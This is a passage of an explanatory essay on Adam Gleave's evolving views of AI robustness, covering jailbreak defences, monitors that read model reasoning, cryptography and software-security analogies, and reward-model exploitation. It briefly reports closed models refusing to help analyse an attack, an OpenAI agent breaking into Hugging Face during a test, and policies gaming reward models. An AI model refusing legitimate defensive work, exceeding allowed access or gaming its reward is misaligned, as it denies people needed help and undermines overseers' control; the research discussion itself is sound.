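Part of the 20% came from the possibility that robustness improves as systems become more capable. Current systems may be easy to fool because they are still incompetent in many ways. KataGo, for example, struggles with positions that require careful counting. Truly intelligent systems might not have such flaws, but on this view they are probably decades away. Gleave thought a solution unlikely if transformative AI came within ten years, given how little progress there had been in the previous ten.

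FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard suggests that robustness depends more on targeted work than on general capability. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted jailbreaks much better on biological weapons than on chemical or nuclear ones, and general capability can't easily explain such a difference within one model. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a summer 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave attributes the difference to developers having started with biology, where the line between harmless and dangerous questions is also clearer, and to the year or so that good safeguards take to develop.

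The 45% estimate depended on money and automated research. Once much of the world economy relied on vulnerable AI, Gleave expected spending on robustness to rival all of today's spending on information security, or even a country's defence budget. But he now expects attackers to work harder too, because breaking into a more capable model is worth more to them.

Gleave gave the 35% figure because advances in machine learning usually help both attackers and defenders, so systems built in 2040 might resist every attack from 2020 and still fall to newer ones. Gleave also pointed out that human intelligence doesn't protect people from manipulation. The first reason looks weaker now that some models are far harder to jailbreak than others released at about the same time. The second has held up well. Gleave says many of the best jailbreaks are "like social engineering a rather credulous individual".

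### How Gleave changed his mind

In October 2024, Gleave still considered jailbreaks far from solved (*Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*). By September 2025, he was cautiously optimistic about combining several layers of defence (*Full-Stack AI Safety*, The Cognitive Revolution). In the 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, after a decade of scepticism, he said that defenders now seem to have the advantage in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed, extended help with harmful requests.

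His reason is that this kind of attack has to achieve much more than an attack on an image classifier, which only has to change a label. A jailbroken model has to understand a harmful request and comply with it for thousands of tokens, while other programs monitor its reasoning and answers. Gleave finds that even a jailbroken model usually mentions the harmful plan in its written reasoning, where a monitor can detect it.

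He thinks a single well-made layer might catch 80% of attacks or more. If two layers each caught 80% and failed independently, 4% of attacks would get past both. But different layers tend to miss the same attacks, so the real figure would be between 4% and 20%.

Gleave's team can still find a universal jailbreak in the leading models with a few weeks' work, and has never needed more than a few hours for a model whose weights are public. According to AI Frontiers' short biography *Adam Gleave*, FAR.AI has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer. But Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic claims nobody has found one for its model Claude Mythos.

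Gleave's public change of mind deserves some attention because he was a sceptic and has tested these models more closely than most people. But his 2023 probabilities covered every way of exploiting an AI system to cause a catastrophe, while his 2026 judgement covers one kind of misuse, so it is not a new estimate of the same probability.

Other experts haven't become more optimistic. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, argues that the move to language models has made matters worse. After Carlini's talk, Gleave asked him whether text might be easier to defend than images, since an attacker has to choose from a fixed set of tokens. Carlini agreed that it might, but said he could find out within two days whether an image defence worked, and he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model.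 If he is right, even experts may struggle to tell whether a new language-model defence is real progress or has just been poorly tested.

### What cryptography had

Cryptography is the most encouraging precedent, because its designers also failed for a long time before they succeeded. As Gleave recounts in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, both sides in the Second World War read many of each other's coded messages. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) appeared in 1975, and codebreakers defeated it in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), dates from 2001 and has withstood wide scrutiny since.

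Two changes seem to have mattered most. Cryptographers learned to define security exactly, usually as a game between a defender and an attacker with limited computing power, so everyone could agree on what counted as a break. They also found ways to make the attacker's work grow far faster than the defender's. Trying every possible *n*-bit key can take 2^*n* attempts. DES has 56-bit keys, so there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ of them, few enough to search. The shortest AES keys have 128 bits, which makes the search about 5 × 10²¹ times longer, but an ordinary computer can still encrypt a message almost instantly.

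Nobody has proved that the encryption standard AES is secure. People trust it because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so machine learning might not need a complete proof of robustness either.

Machine learning lacks counterparts to both changes. Its usual exact definition of robustness, the norm bound, doesn't cover jailbreaks or most other real attacks. It also has nothing like key length. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key, but in experiments by Howe and colleagues, doubling the adversarial training less than doubled the attacker's work.

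The way networks learn may be a deeper obstacle. An attacker can't guess a good cipher's key step by step, because a nearly correct key looks no better than any other wrong key. But training a network requires a gradient, which attackers can also use to improve an adversarial input step by step. As Carlini put it in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Classifiers that check digital signatures make the attacker solve a hard problem, but nobody has found a way to do this for ordinary photographs.

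Cryptography may eventually help with models whose weights are public. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini describes indistinguishability obfuscation, which could in principle let people run a program on their own computers without learning anything about how it works. The technique is nowhere near practical for large models, and attackers could still try to jailbreak the obfuscated model.

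Cryptography is also only one example, and people cite it because it ended well. It shows that decades of failure don't rule out success, but it provides little evidence about how likely success is.

### How software became harder to attack

Software security improved without a single decisive idea. Programmers made operating systems much harder to attack through many partial measures, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs and fixing flaws soon after someone reports them.

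Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that defences for language models are starting to work in a similar way. Retraining a large model after each new jailbreak is slow and expensive, but retraining a separate filter is cheap. An attacker can use a new jailbreak quietly for a while, but heavy use will probably reveal it, and the developer can then block it. This limits what an attacker gains from each jailbreak, even though the model itself is no more robust.

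The comparison has limits. A programmer can often correct the exact line of code that causes a flaw, whereas further training of KataGo stopped one ring attack but left it open to others. Flaws in a neural network are easier to search for, however. Carlini notes in his talk that nobody can use a gradient to find the bugs in an ordinary compiled program, so people have to find them one at a time. This difference helps both attackers and developers who want to test a model before releasing it.

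### Could AI systems find the breakthrough?

Gleave argued in 2023 that AI would make robustness research cheaper, and there are early signs of this. The verification tool that two researchers built with an AI coding assistant came second in the 2026 competition. OpenAI already has models attack one another as part of safety training. AI agents can also break some published defences.

In each of these successes, a computer can check the result. It can check whether an image fools a classifier and, in principle, whether a proof is correct, but not whether a new defence will survive attacks that nobody has invented yet. Automated research will therefore probably produce new attacks and better proofs before it produces a new kind of defence.

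A conceptual breakthrough may also require a kind of judgement that AI systems still lack. When FAR.AI tested the four leading models, jailbreak combinations chosen with an expert's help worked on more subjects than random combinations did. Gleave thinks people are still better than AI agents at recognising patterns that will generalise, while agents tend to keep improving a narrow solution. This is one team's impression, and newer agents may already be better.

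Attackers gain the same tools. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Google disrupted an attacker who had used AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. During a test, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When OpenAI investigated, it had to use a model with public weights because the closed models refused to help analyse the attack. Safeguards can therefore leave defenders with worse tools than attackers.

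Faster research would help defenders more than attackers if a defense comparable to a modern cipher exists. Defenders would only have to find it once, and further research by attackers would achieve little. If no such defense exists, faster research could help both sides equally.

### Can developers manage without robust models?

Gleave's main concern in the 2023 essay was an attack that happens during training. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how good an answer is. The language model then learns to give answers that score well:

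$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward model's score for an answer *y*, and π is the language model's policy, meaning the probability it gives each answer. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training will tend to find them, which in effect makes training an adversarial attack on the reward model.

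In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave prefers training methods that tolerate faulty helper models over trying to make the helpers robust. Many researchers have already worked on robustness and made little progress. He suggests using several different kinds of helpers, so that at least one may give a warning when the others fail. Developers could also restore an earlier version of the main model each time they correct the reward model, then repeat the training. The reward model would then only have to avoid being exploited in the same way repeatedly.

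Critics replied that ordinary training already tolerates many errors in the reward model, because the reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current policy produces. If people keep rating fresh answers, they will mark down any that exploit the reward model, and the developer can retrain it on those ratings. A fragile reward model then mainly means collecting extra ratings, and the critics expected larger models to need fewer of them.

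Gleave mostly accepted this for the simplest kind of training, but warned that the number of ratings might grow exponentially and that the method fails when answers are too complex for people to judge. The critics' argument is convincing as long as people can recognise a bad answer, but once they have to rely on other models to judge, those models' weaknesses matter again. The argument also doesn't apply to a system in public use, where strangers choose the inputs.

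In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini urges safety researchers to choose problems they can solve without first solving adversarial examples, which is close to Gleave's preference.

By 2026 Gleave thought that developers could make AI much safer without a breakthrough. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he puts the existential risk from AI over the next few decades at about 10%, and that careful engineering could reduce it to something like 1%. These numbers are as uncertain as his earlier ones. He also doubts that current safeguards would stop a government that put a lot of work into a jailbreak, and he expects some misuse of any model that answers questions with both harmful and legitimate uses.

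A breakthrough would have to give AI developers an inexpensive way to make attacks too expensive even for a government, as longer keys did for ciphers.
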